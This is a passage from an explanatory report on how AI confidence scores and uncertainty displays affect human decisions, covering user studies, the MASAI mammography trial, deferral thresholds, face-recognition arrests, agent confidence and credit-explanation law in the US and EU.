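People might make better use of a model's uncertainty if they knew the reason for it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this on 208 people, who each assessed eight claims. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage, and they could open two documents with evidence. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

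One group also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which the researchers generated with the phrase-pair method described in the previous section. A second group saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty. The results were as follows:

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
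| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Average rating for helpfulness (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Participants who opened all the documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, their trust in the model or their confidence in their own decisions. Yet people rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, so a high helpfulness rating is not evidence that an explanation improves decisions. Sun's thesis also contains this experiment, so the two publications count as one result.

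All three groups saw the model's certainty, so the experiment compares ways of explaining uncertainty and does not test whether showing it helps. Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents may also have made up for a missing explanation. Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the certainty in 31%.

The certainty also couldn't have helped anyone identify errors in this experiment, because the researchers balanced the claims so that right and wrong verdicts were equally likely to have high certainty. People still used the verdict more often when certainty was high (63%) than when it was low (47%).

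The percentages may also have confused people. The model rated a claim about windmills "false" with a certainty of 31%. With only two possible verdicts, the likelier one has a probability of at least 50%, so 31% can't be the probability that the verdict is correct. The researchers calculated certainty from the entropy. If the figure is 1 minus the entropy in bits, 31% corresponds to a probability of about 81%. But a reader could easily take 31% to mean that the verdict was probably wrong.

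An explanation can also be uncertain because it relies on uncertain measurements. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compares two ways of dealing with this: displaying the uncertainty in each feature's contribution to the prediction, and giving less weight to features with uncertain measurements and more to the rest. In an example about wine quality, the second method reduces the contribution of alcohol from 2.5 to 1.3. Displaying the uncertainty improved people's understanding and trust, but it took them more time and did not improve their decisions. Reducing the weight of uncertain features improved both trust and decisions.

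Ordinary explanations can encourage people to accept a model's errors. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students assessed chest X-rays with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. Written explanations made them rely on the model too much, though adding a saliency map reduced this overreliance.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw a model's answer and then an explanation. They became more confident, but their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it. The researchers had told them that the model had been right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by following it. People who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to switch to the model's, so a display's effect also depends on how sure people already are.

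### What readers infer from a language model's answers

Readers often see a language model's answer without a confidence value, so they have to judge its reliability from the text. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.60 in each of 100 answers and is right on 60 of them, but writes them all in an assured tone. The model's calibration error is zero, but if readers give each answer an 80% chance of being correct, theirs is 0.20.

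*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) calls this difference the calibration gap. It also describes a discrimination gap, the difference between how well the model's confidence and readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers chose the type of explanation based on the model's confidence, both gaps shrank for all three models they tested. Readers' confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models'.

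These results concern what readers believe, and better beliefs may not lead to better decisions. The approach also depends on the model's confidence values being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In the financial documents test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90 to nearly all its answers, including the wrong ones. Matching its wording to those values would have made right and wrong answers sound equally certain.

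### Prediction sets

A prediction set gives people a list of possible answers instead of a number. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment on whether such lists make people faster and more accurate. The researchers registered their plan in advance and compared two kinds of set with the same coverage, so that neither had the advantage of containing the right answer more often. They concluded that conformal sets help people make better decisions.

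*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for people to use a prediction set is not well defined, and that researchers still don't clearly understand how these sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty.

Consider two patients and the cut-off from the earlier example, where a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set:

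| | No cancer | Early-stage cancer | Advanced cancer | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | {no cancer, early-stage cancer} |
| Patient C | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.02 | {no cancer, early-stage cancer} |

The sets are identical, but the model gives patient B a 60% probability of cancer and patient C 33%. A doctor who orders an invasive test whenever cancer is more likely than not would test patient B but not patient C, a distinction she could not make from the sets.

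She would also have to decide whether to choose a diagnosis outside the set. If she never does, and the set has 90% coverage, her accuracy can't exceed 90%. A doctor who is right 95% of the time without help would then become less accurate. To avoid this, she has to reject every diagnosis in the set in some cases, and the set doesn't indicate which cases those are.

### When can a display help?

Analyst B benefits from the confidence values because she is more accurate than the model when its confidence is low. A radiologist may have a similar advantage if she has examined the patient or can look up earlier scans. Someone who sees only the information the model used is less likely to have this advantage.

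The confidence must also be calibrated for the cases at hand. Suppose a new scanner makes the model's high and low confidence values occur at random. Analyst B would then follow the model on a random half of the cases and use her own judgement on the other half. She and the model are each right on 75% of a random half, so the gain of 7.5 percentage points disappears. If the values were reversed, she would follow the model where it is right only 55% of the time and overrule it where it is right 95% of the time. Her accuracy would fall to 67.5%, below the 75% she would reach by ignoring the model.

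People also need time to act on the display. If analyst B can assess only 100 of the 500 low-confidence cases and must accept the model's answer on the other 400, her accuracy drops from 82.5% to 76.5%. Attention may matter too. McGrath and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which uncertainty intervals increased trust only when people had little else to think about.

Checking a doubtful output also has to be easy. According to Warren and colleagues, people in earlier experiments clicked on links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, where the documents opened next to the verdict, 64% of participants read both documents for every claim.

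## Can a confidence threshold safeguard high-stakes decisions?

Many systems use a score to decide who handles a case before anyone has looked at it. A clinic may send a mammogram to one radiologist or two, and a lender may approve some applications automatically and pass the rest to an employee. The best evidence that this can work comes from breast cancer screening.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

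European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need only one. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could also display marks on suspicious areas. The riskiest 1% of mammograms were flagged, and radiologists were meant to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

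The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the detected cancers and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

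| | With the risk score | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Using the risk score, radiologists detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate at most 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20% but did not establish a reduction.

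The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the score and 93 without it. That is 11 fewer, while screening with the score detected 76 more cancers. Double reading might have found some of the extra cancers at a later round, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are a common source of overdiagnosis. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also used only one program, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists at a single unit.

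### What such a trial can and cannot validate

MASAI compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the threshold. The radiologists saw the software's marks and may have looked harder at a mammogram with a score of 10, as Hernström and colleagues intended. They also often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women whose mammograms had the extra flag. A clinic that hid the marks, or recalled every woman with a flag, would be using a procedure the trial didn't test.

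The trial also doesn't explain any single reading. Suppose a woman's mammogram gets a score of 6, one radiologist clears it, and a year later she learns she has cancer. MASAI supports the clinic's decision to use the procedure, but it can't show which features of the image led to the 6 or whether a second radiologist would have noticed the tumour.

A risk score is also different from confidence in an output. Transpara's developers set its scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, which means a 10 is a rank, not a probability. In the MASAI trial, 3,800 women had a score of 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had this score. If the same share applied in MASAI, about 300 of the 338 detected cancers were among these women, giving them a risk of about 8%, compared with less than 0.1% for women with lower scores.

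"No cancer" would then be the more likely answer at every score, and it would be right about 92% of the time at a score of 10 and over 99.9% of the time below that. In this population, the mammograms with the highest risk are also the most uncertain. In a clinic for women who have already found a lump, the highest-risk images would no longer be the most uncertain. An image with a 97% probability of cancer is riskier than one with a 50% probability, but its answer is much less uncertain. A rule based on risk would send the 97% image to two doctors, while a rule based on confidence might send it to none.

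### Letting the software decide the confident cases

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system in which software reads some mammograms without a radiologist. The software estimates its uncertainty about each mammogram, classifies those with very low uncertainty, and refers the rest to a radiologist. A second component looks for missed cancers after the radiologist's reading.

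Hospital Healthcare reports that one version of this system could automate 60.7% of the scans. Together, the software and the radiologists reached a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 93.8%, both higher than for a radiologist alone. But the analysis was retrospective, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew the software had already removed the easy cases. Several members of the team, including Leibig, worked for Vara, the company that funded the study.

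Evidence from routine use is also favourable. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the German PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, at almost the same recall rate. PRAIM was not randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists in the two groups may explain part of the gain.

A risk score and an uncertainty estimate reflect only the model's assessment of a case, but whether a referral helps also depends on the doctor. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, therefore introduces CoDoC, a separate program that learns when to defer to a doctor. According to Analytics India Magazine, CoDoC uses past cases to compare the model's accuracy with the doctors' at different levels of model confidence.

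A system of this kind can then refer a case to a doctor whenever doctors have been right more often than the model at that level of confidence, the same rule that helped analyst B in the previous section. The confidence values do not need to be calibrated, because it relies on the recorded accuracy at each level. The system needs records in which doctors and the model assessed the same kind of case, and those records can go out of date. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the setting of the research as hypothetical, so the research does not show how CoDoC would affect patients.

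Doctors may also be least reliable on the cases that a model refers to them. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, reports on a Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues in which combining software with radiologists cut the workload by 38% without changing the recall or detection rates. Radiologists made more mistakes on mammograms for which the software's uncertainty was higher. A hospital that sets its threshold using the radiologists' average error rate will therefore overestimate how accurately they read the referred cases.

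### Higher average accuracy, wider gaps

A threshold can make a system more accurate on average and less accurate for one group. In this invented example, a hospital accepts a model's diagnosis only when the confidence is high:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct, all cases | 810 (90%) | 70 (70%) | 880 (88%) |
| Accepted | 700 | 50 | 750 |
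| Correct, accepted cases | 679 (97%) | 30 (60%) | 709 (94.5%) |

The threshold raises overall accuracy from 88% to 94.5%. In the smaller group, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 37 percentage points. The hospital also accepts a diagnosis for only half of the smaller group, compared with 78% of the larger one.

This happens because the errors fall at different confidence levels in the two groups. In the larger group, most errors have low confidence, so the threshold removes them. In the smaller group, 20 of the 30 errors have high confidence, perhaps because the model relies on a shortcut that fails for these patients. The threshold therefore removes only 10 wrong diagnoses, along with 40 correct ones. Raising the threshold further might make matters worse.

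If the hospital sends the remaining cases to a doctor who is right 95% of the time, errors fall by about two thirds in the larger group (from 90 to 31) but by only a quarter in the smaller group (from 30 to between 22 and 23). To protect the smaller group, the hospital would have to review all 100 cases in that group or improve the model.

Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), using five datasets of images and text, that abstaining more often can widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups and sometimes lower a group's accuracy outright. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, a threshold improved the results for all groups. A confidence threshold is therefore a poor way to fix a model that is already less accurate for one group.

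### Uncertainty as a pretext

The unequal effects above are unintended, but an institution could also produce them on purpose. Suppose a lender wants fewer customers from one district but does not want to reject them openly. If its model outputs low confidence for these applicants, the system can withhold a decision and send them to a review that takes months, and many will give up. The lender can claim it was being careful, and an accuracy audit would find nothing wrong because the model's predicted labels remain correct.

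Rabanser and colleagues showed in *Confidential Guardian* (2025) that a model's owner can lower the model's confidence for chosen kinds of people while keeping its predictions accurate. They also proposed a two-part audit. First, an auditor runs the model on a reference set of cases with known answers and looks for groups in which it is right far more often than its confidence implies. Second, the institution uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that the confidence values come from the model in actual use. The institution therefore can't show the auditor one model and use another on customers, and it can still keep the model secret.

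The audit depends on who is in the reference set. Suppose the model reports a confidence of 0.60 for applicants from the district but is right about 95% of them. If the set contains 40 such applicants and the model is right about 38, the auditor can be almost certain that 0.60 is too low. If it contains only three and the model is right about all of them, the auditor has learned little, because that would happen 22% of the time even if 0.60 were accurate.

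Unusually low confidence can also have an innocent cause, such as a change in the applicants, so the audit can show that the confidence is wrong but can't show that this was deliberate. A lender that hasn't manipulated its model's confidence can still drive applicants away by understaffing the review. Auditors should therefore also check how long referred applicants wait and how many eventually get a loan.

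Another protection is to show the reviewer what the model would have answered. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) write about medicine in *Second opinion needed*, but their view of abstention also applies here. They want abstention to alert a person to a doubtful case and see no need to hide the model's output. An employee who sees "likely to repay" on one referred application after another has a reason to ask why the system referred them.

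### When police act on a match score

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera, with the faces in a database. The software ranks those faces by a similarity score, which is easy to mistake for confidence that two images show the same person. The probability that they do also depends on the size of the database and on whether the culprit is in it.

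Suppose one in 100,000 pairs of different people scores above the threshold, and police search 5 million photographs. They can expect about 50 false matches. If the culprit is also among the matches, a person picked from them at random has about a 2% chance of being the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, every match is wrong, however high its score.

In the best-known wrongful arrest, Michigan police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop, and face-recognition software returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The report to the detectives stated that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest, The New York Times reported in 2020. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on video, and she chose Williams. Police arrested him in January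 2020 and held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2023, after another face-recognition match and line-up, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed.

The line-up added little independent evidence against Williams. The software had selected his photograph because it resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared the line-up with the same video was likely to choose him too. A higher threshold would not have solved this problem, because an innocent person who passes it will look even more like the culprit.

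The rules that followed restrict what officers may do after a match. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone. They also may not rely on a line-up that directly follows a match unless independent evidence links the person to the crime. The settlement requires officer training and an audit of earlier cases in which a match led to an arrest warrant.

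### Agents that act in many steps

Language-model agents carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching for information, using other software and writing to customers. An agent's confidence in each step does not determine how likely the whole task is to succeed, which limits the protection gained by stopping the agent whenever its confidence in a step falls below a threshold.

Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The agent gives each step a confidence of 0.90, and at each step it is right in 90% of tasks. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet the success rate could be almost anything:

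| Where the errors occur | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| All in the same tasks | 90% |
| Independently of each other | 35% |
| Never two in the same task | 0% |

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact relationship is

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two results

The covariance is positive if errors tend to occur together, but calibration tests on single steps don't measure it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, expect errors to be correlated because each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs, and they found such links in real runs.

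A task can also fail when every step looks right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders groceries and adds the delivery to a calendar. Each program it used reported success, and the agent was 90% confident. But it had left out the delivery slot, so the date defaulted to the same day.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Combining results from all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks, just as good overall calibration can hide overconfidence in a small group of patients.

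Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three ways of estimating confidence in a whole task, using five models and four sets of tasks such as customer service for an airline. The first used the token probabilities of the agent's actions. The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the steps. These are AUROC values for two models on the telecommunications tasks, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

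| | First action only | Average over all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Averaging turned a misleading signal into a useful one for the first model and did the opposite for the second. The values are imprecise, often by 0.10 or more in either direction, but a developer who chose the method based on one model's results could clearly get a bad result on another.

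The other two methods did better overall. Asking the model to assess its completed run was the best low-compute option in most settings, but comparing several runs of the same task often worked best. No method was reliable for every model and set of tasks. Repeated runs are also hard to arrange outside a test environment, since an agent can't refund the same customer four times to check its consistency.

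Zhang, Zhu and colleagues propose XConf, which uses an agent's record instead. It stores each past task with the agent's stated confidence and the outcome. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar past tasks with a similar stated confidence and calculates their success rate. It then shows the model some of this record, asks for a revised confidence and averages that with the success rate. If an agent's stated confidence is 0.90 but it has succeeded on only 60% of comparable tasks, the estimate falls.

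When the agents declined the 10% of tasks with the lowest estimates, their success rate on the rest rose by up to 8.7 percentage points. The best result is close to the maximum gain from declining a tenth of the tasks, which is 10 points. However, the method needs a reliable record of outcomes, which doesn't exist for a new kind of task.

A low confidence estimate is of little use if it comes after the agent has sent a payment. Lin and colleagues argue that a system should estimate during the task whether stepping in would change the outcome. Suppose one task has a 60% chance of success, which asking the customer a question would raise to 90%, and another has a 30% chance that no question would improve. A threshold based on confidence alone would interrupt the second task first, although asking would help only in the first.

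### What makes a threshold answerable

An institution should be able to justify the threshold it uses, which requires stating how much harm it will accept in return for less work. MASAI is a good example. Before the results were known, its researchers weighed the reduction in workload against the risk of missed cancers and decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. A hospital that uses a threshold of 0.90 because it was the software's default has made a similar trade without knowing how much harm it is accepting.

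The institution also has to test the threshold on its own cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* describes an evaluation of a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model detected only about a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

Even a good model may need a new threshold when it moves from past data to live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software in the British National Health Service. The software was more sensitive than the first human reader on past mammograms. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care, they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold.

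A software update can have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian data, version 1.7 of the mammography program Transpara gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. MASAI used version 1.7, so a clinic that installs a newer version may get better results, but it can't assume that a score of 10 selects the same women.

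Results should include the answer rate and the accuracy of accepted outputs for each group, since the example above would have looked like an improvement in the overall figures. The British evaluation found no systematic differences between demographic groups. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, which Swedish clinics do not routinely collect for privacy reasons, so it can't show whether results differ between racial or ethnic groups.

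To make later checks possible, the institution should record each case's score, threshold, software version, final decision-maker and outcome. The outcome is hardest to obtain for cases that the software decided alone, because nobody looks at them again. Suppose the software clears 60,000 mammograms and misses a cancer in one in every 1,000. Radiologists who recheck a random sample of 600 would find, on average, fewer than one of the 60 missed cancers, even if they overlook nothing. The MASAI researchers instead linked their records to a cancer registry, which also covers women whose screening result was clear.

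Finally, a named person has to be responsible for the threshold, with the authority to change it or switch the system off. Otherwise the developer can blame the hospital's settings, the hospital can blame the developer's validation, and both can blame the doctor who followed the score. The person responsible also has to decide in advance what happens when the system produces no score. In MASAI, software failures left 342 women without one, and their mammograms went to standard double reading.

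## Does a confidence score count as a reason for a decision?

An institution that refuses someone a loan should be able to account for the refusal, and a confidence score alone provides little of what that requires. The applicant needs grounds she can contest, a reviewer needs a record to check, and some person or organisation has to answer for the result.

Suppose a woman with low debts and a southern postcode applies to a lender that uses model B, which predicts repayment from the postcode alone. The model gives her a 0.30 probability of repaying, and the lender requires 0.80. Her rejection letter states only that the system is 70% confident she would default. She can't tell from this that the decision was based on her postcode, so if an employee had mistyped it, she would have no reason to suspect an error. She could argue that 70% is too high, but only the lender has the repayment records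 she would need to prove it.

A reviewer who has the score and the threshold can confirm that 0.30 is below 0.80. With enough past cases, he can also test the model's calibration. But to check whether the lender used the right data and a proper reason, he needs the inputs, the model version and a way to rerun it. The score also doesn't show who chose the model, who set the threshold or who can reverse the refusal.

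### A low score under American credit law

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone consumer credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

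The lender may still mention the score. In a sample letter from the CFPB, the lender tells the applicant that she did not get enough points and then lists four reasons, including her type of occupation and the number of recent inquiries on her credit report.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one that seems odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. A lender with model B would therefore have to name the postcode. But it would not have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it could list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

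The interpretation describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented figures and a pass mark of 200, the two methods might give these results:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
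|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 50 | 55 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Bank references | 40 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 65 | 45 | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 120 | 200 | 80 | 265 | 145 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name recent inquiries and length of residence under the first method, but debt and recent inquiries under the second. Both lists comply with the rule, but only the second includes the applicant's debt. Feature attributions for more complex models also depend on the cases the developer chooses for comparison.

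Some lenders use the score to decide clear cases and pass those in a "gray band" to an employee, much like the deferral systems in the previous section. If the employee refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both the scoring system and the employee's assessment. "Our model was unsure" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't identify a factor from either. A lender may give an incomplete application as its reason only if it has too little data to decide and the applicant could supply the missing information.

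According to Mondaq, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that these rules require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons even when they use a black-box model, whose workings they may not fully understand. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that pick reasons from the sample forms when those reasons do not fit the case. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not change the regulation or its official interpretation, which still require the actual reasons.

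An amendment to Regulation B affects what applicants can do with a reason once they have it. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes the amendment, which was made in April 2026 and removed the "effects test". The agency now holds that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The US Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her can still correct a wrong address, but she will find it harder to argue under Regulation B that the effect of postcodes on a racial group bars the lender from using them at all.

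### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

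When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, sometimes neither takes responsibility for the decision. The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, concerned a woman who did not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. The agency told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

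The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score if it had not made the decision, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it.

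The judgment describes SCHUFA's scoring as placing a person in a group with comparable characteristics and predicting that she will behave as they did. The resulting score is a probability about a group, with the limits described earlier, but the court treated it as a decision about one person because of its consequences for her. The judgment also quotes a German provision that forbids lenders from using scores calculated only from address data. Using Model B's scores would break that rule no matter how well calibrated they were, although the referring court doubted whether the provision was compatible with the GDPR.

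Article 22 covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a confidence threshold can change an applicant's rights. If a lender lets its model reject applicants when its confidence score is high and sends the other cases to an employee, the applicants rejected by the model can rely on Article 22. Those whose cases go to the employee may not be able to, unless the employee draws so strongly on the score that SCHUFA applies. Yet both groups may have equally good reasons to want an explanation.

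The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between the member states appeared to drop that change. The package was still under discussion in March 2026.

### An explanation has to go beyond the formula

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked about it, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but the score showed very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

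An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed the minimum the agency should disclose, which included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU ruled that the customer has a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The company must explain its model even if the model is complex.

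The judges suggested that telling a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be enough. The applicant in the opening example could learn that model B would have given her 0.91 instead of 0.30 if she had lived in the north. This counterfactual explanation identifies the decisive feature and its effect, which gives her more to contest than the word "postcode" alone, though that word would satisfy Regulation B. The explanation must describe what the lender actually did, so a plausible invented alternative would not be enough.

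Companies often cite trade secrets when they decline to explain a score. Under the ruling, such a company must give the supposedly protected information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this requirement. An applicant can therefore get a short explanation while the court or authority examines the underlying material. This is useful because the applicant may be unable to tell from the explanation alone whether it is true.

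### Accuracy figures and explanations in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers a system's accuracy and explanations of individual decisions in separate articles. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Under Article 13, the instructions must also help the organisation using the system to interpret its output, and must describe known risks and limits. They could include the results of a calibration test or the error rate for each group.

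Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it automatically, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt the police and border authorities.

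An affected person's right to know why she was rejected comes from Article 86, not from any of these three articles. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Neither an overall accuracy of 90% nor a confidence of 70% in her case would be such an explanation.

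Article 86 applies even if an employee makes the final decision, so it can help the applicants whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Mammography software is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so a patient would usually have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of her risk score.

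A 2026 amendment postponed many of these duties. Digital Policy Alert dates the provisional agreement to 7 May and the European Parliament's vote to 16 June. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment had entered into force, with high-risk duties now starting on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on a system being classed as high-risk. Applicants therefore probably can't make much use of it before December 2027, though the rights in the GDPR already apply.

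### Can the doctor review the basis of a recommendation?

American medical law requires an explanation in some cases and evidence of performance in others. Under a 2016 federal statute, certain software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

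The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, intended users and patients, the data it needs, and how it reaches its recommendations. They should also summarise the evidence behind the method and tell the doctor about relevant gaps in a patient's data.

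Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic with 92% confidence. The doctor can't compare that figure with anything in the patient's record. If the program also lists the bacterium found in the blood test, the patient's kidney function and the guideline it applied, she can check each of them and may notice an allergy the program missed. Links to the sources, like the "receipts" for language-model answers discussed earlier, would make checking easier.

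Software that fails the condition is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Programs that analyse medical images can never use the exemption, so a developer of mammography software has to follow the device rules even if its results come with a perfect explanation. The doctor's review of the reasons is therefore a separate safeguard from the regulator's review of performance.

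### Why high probability may not justify a finding

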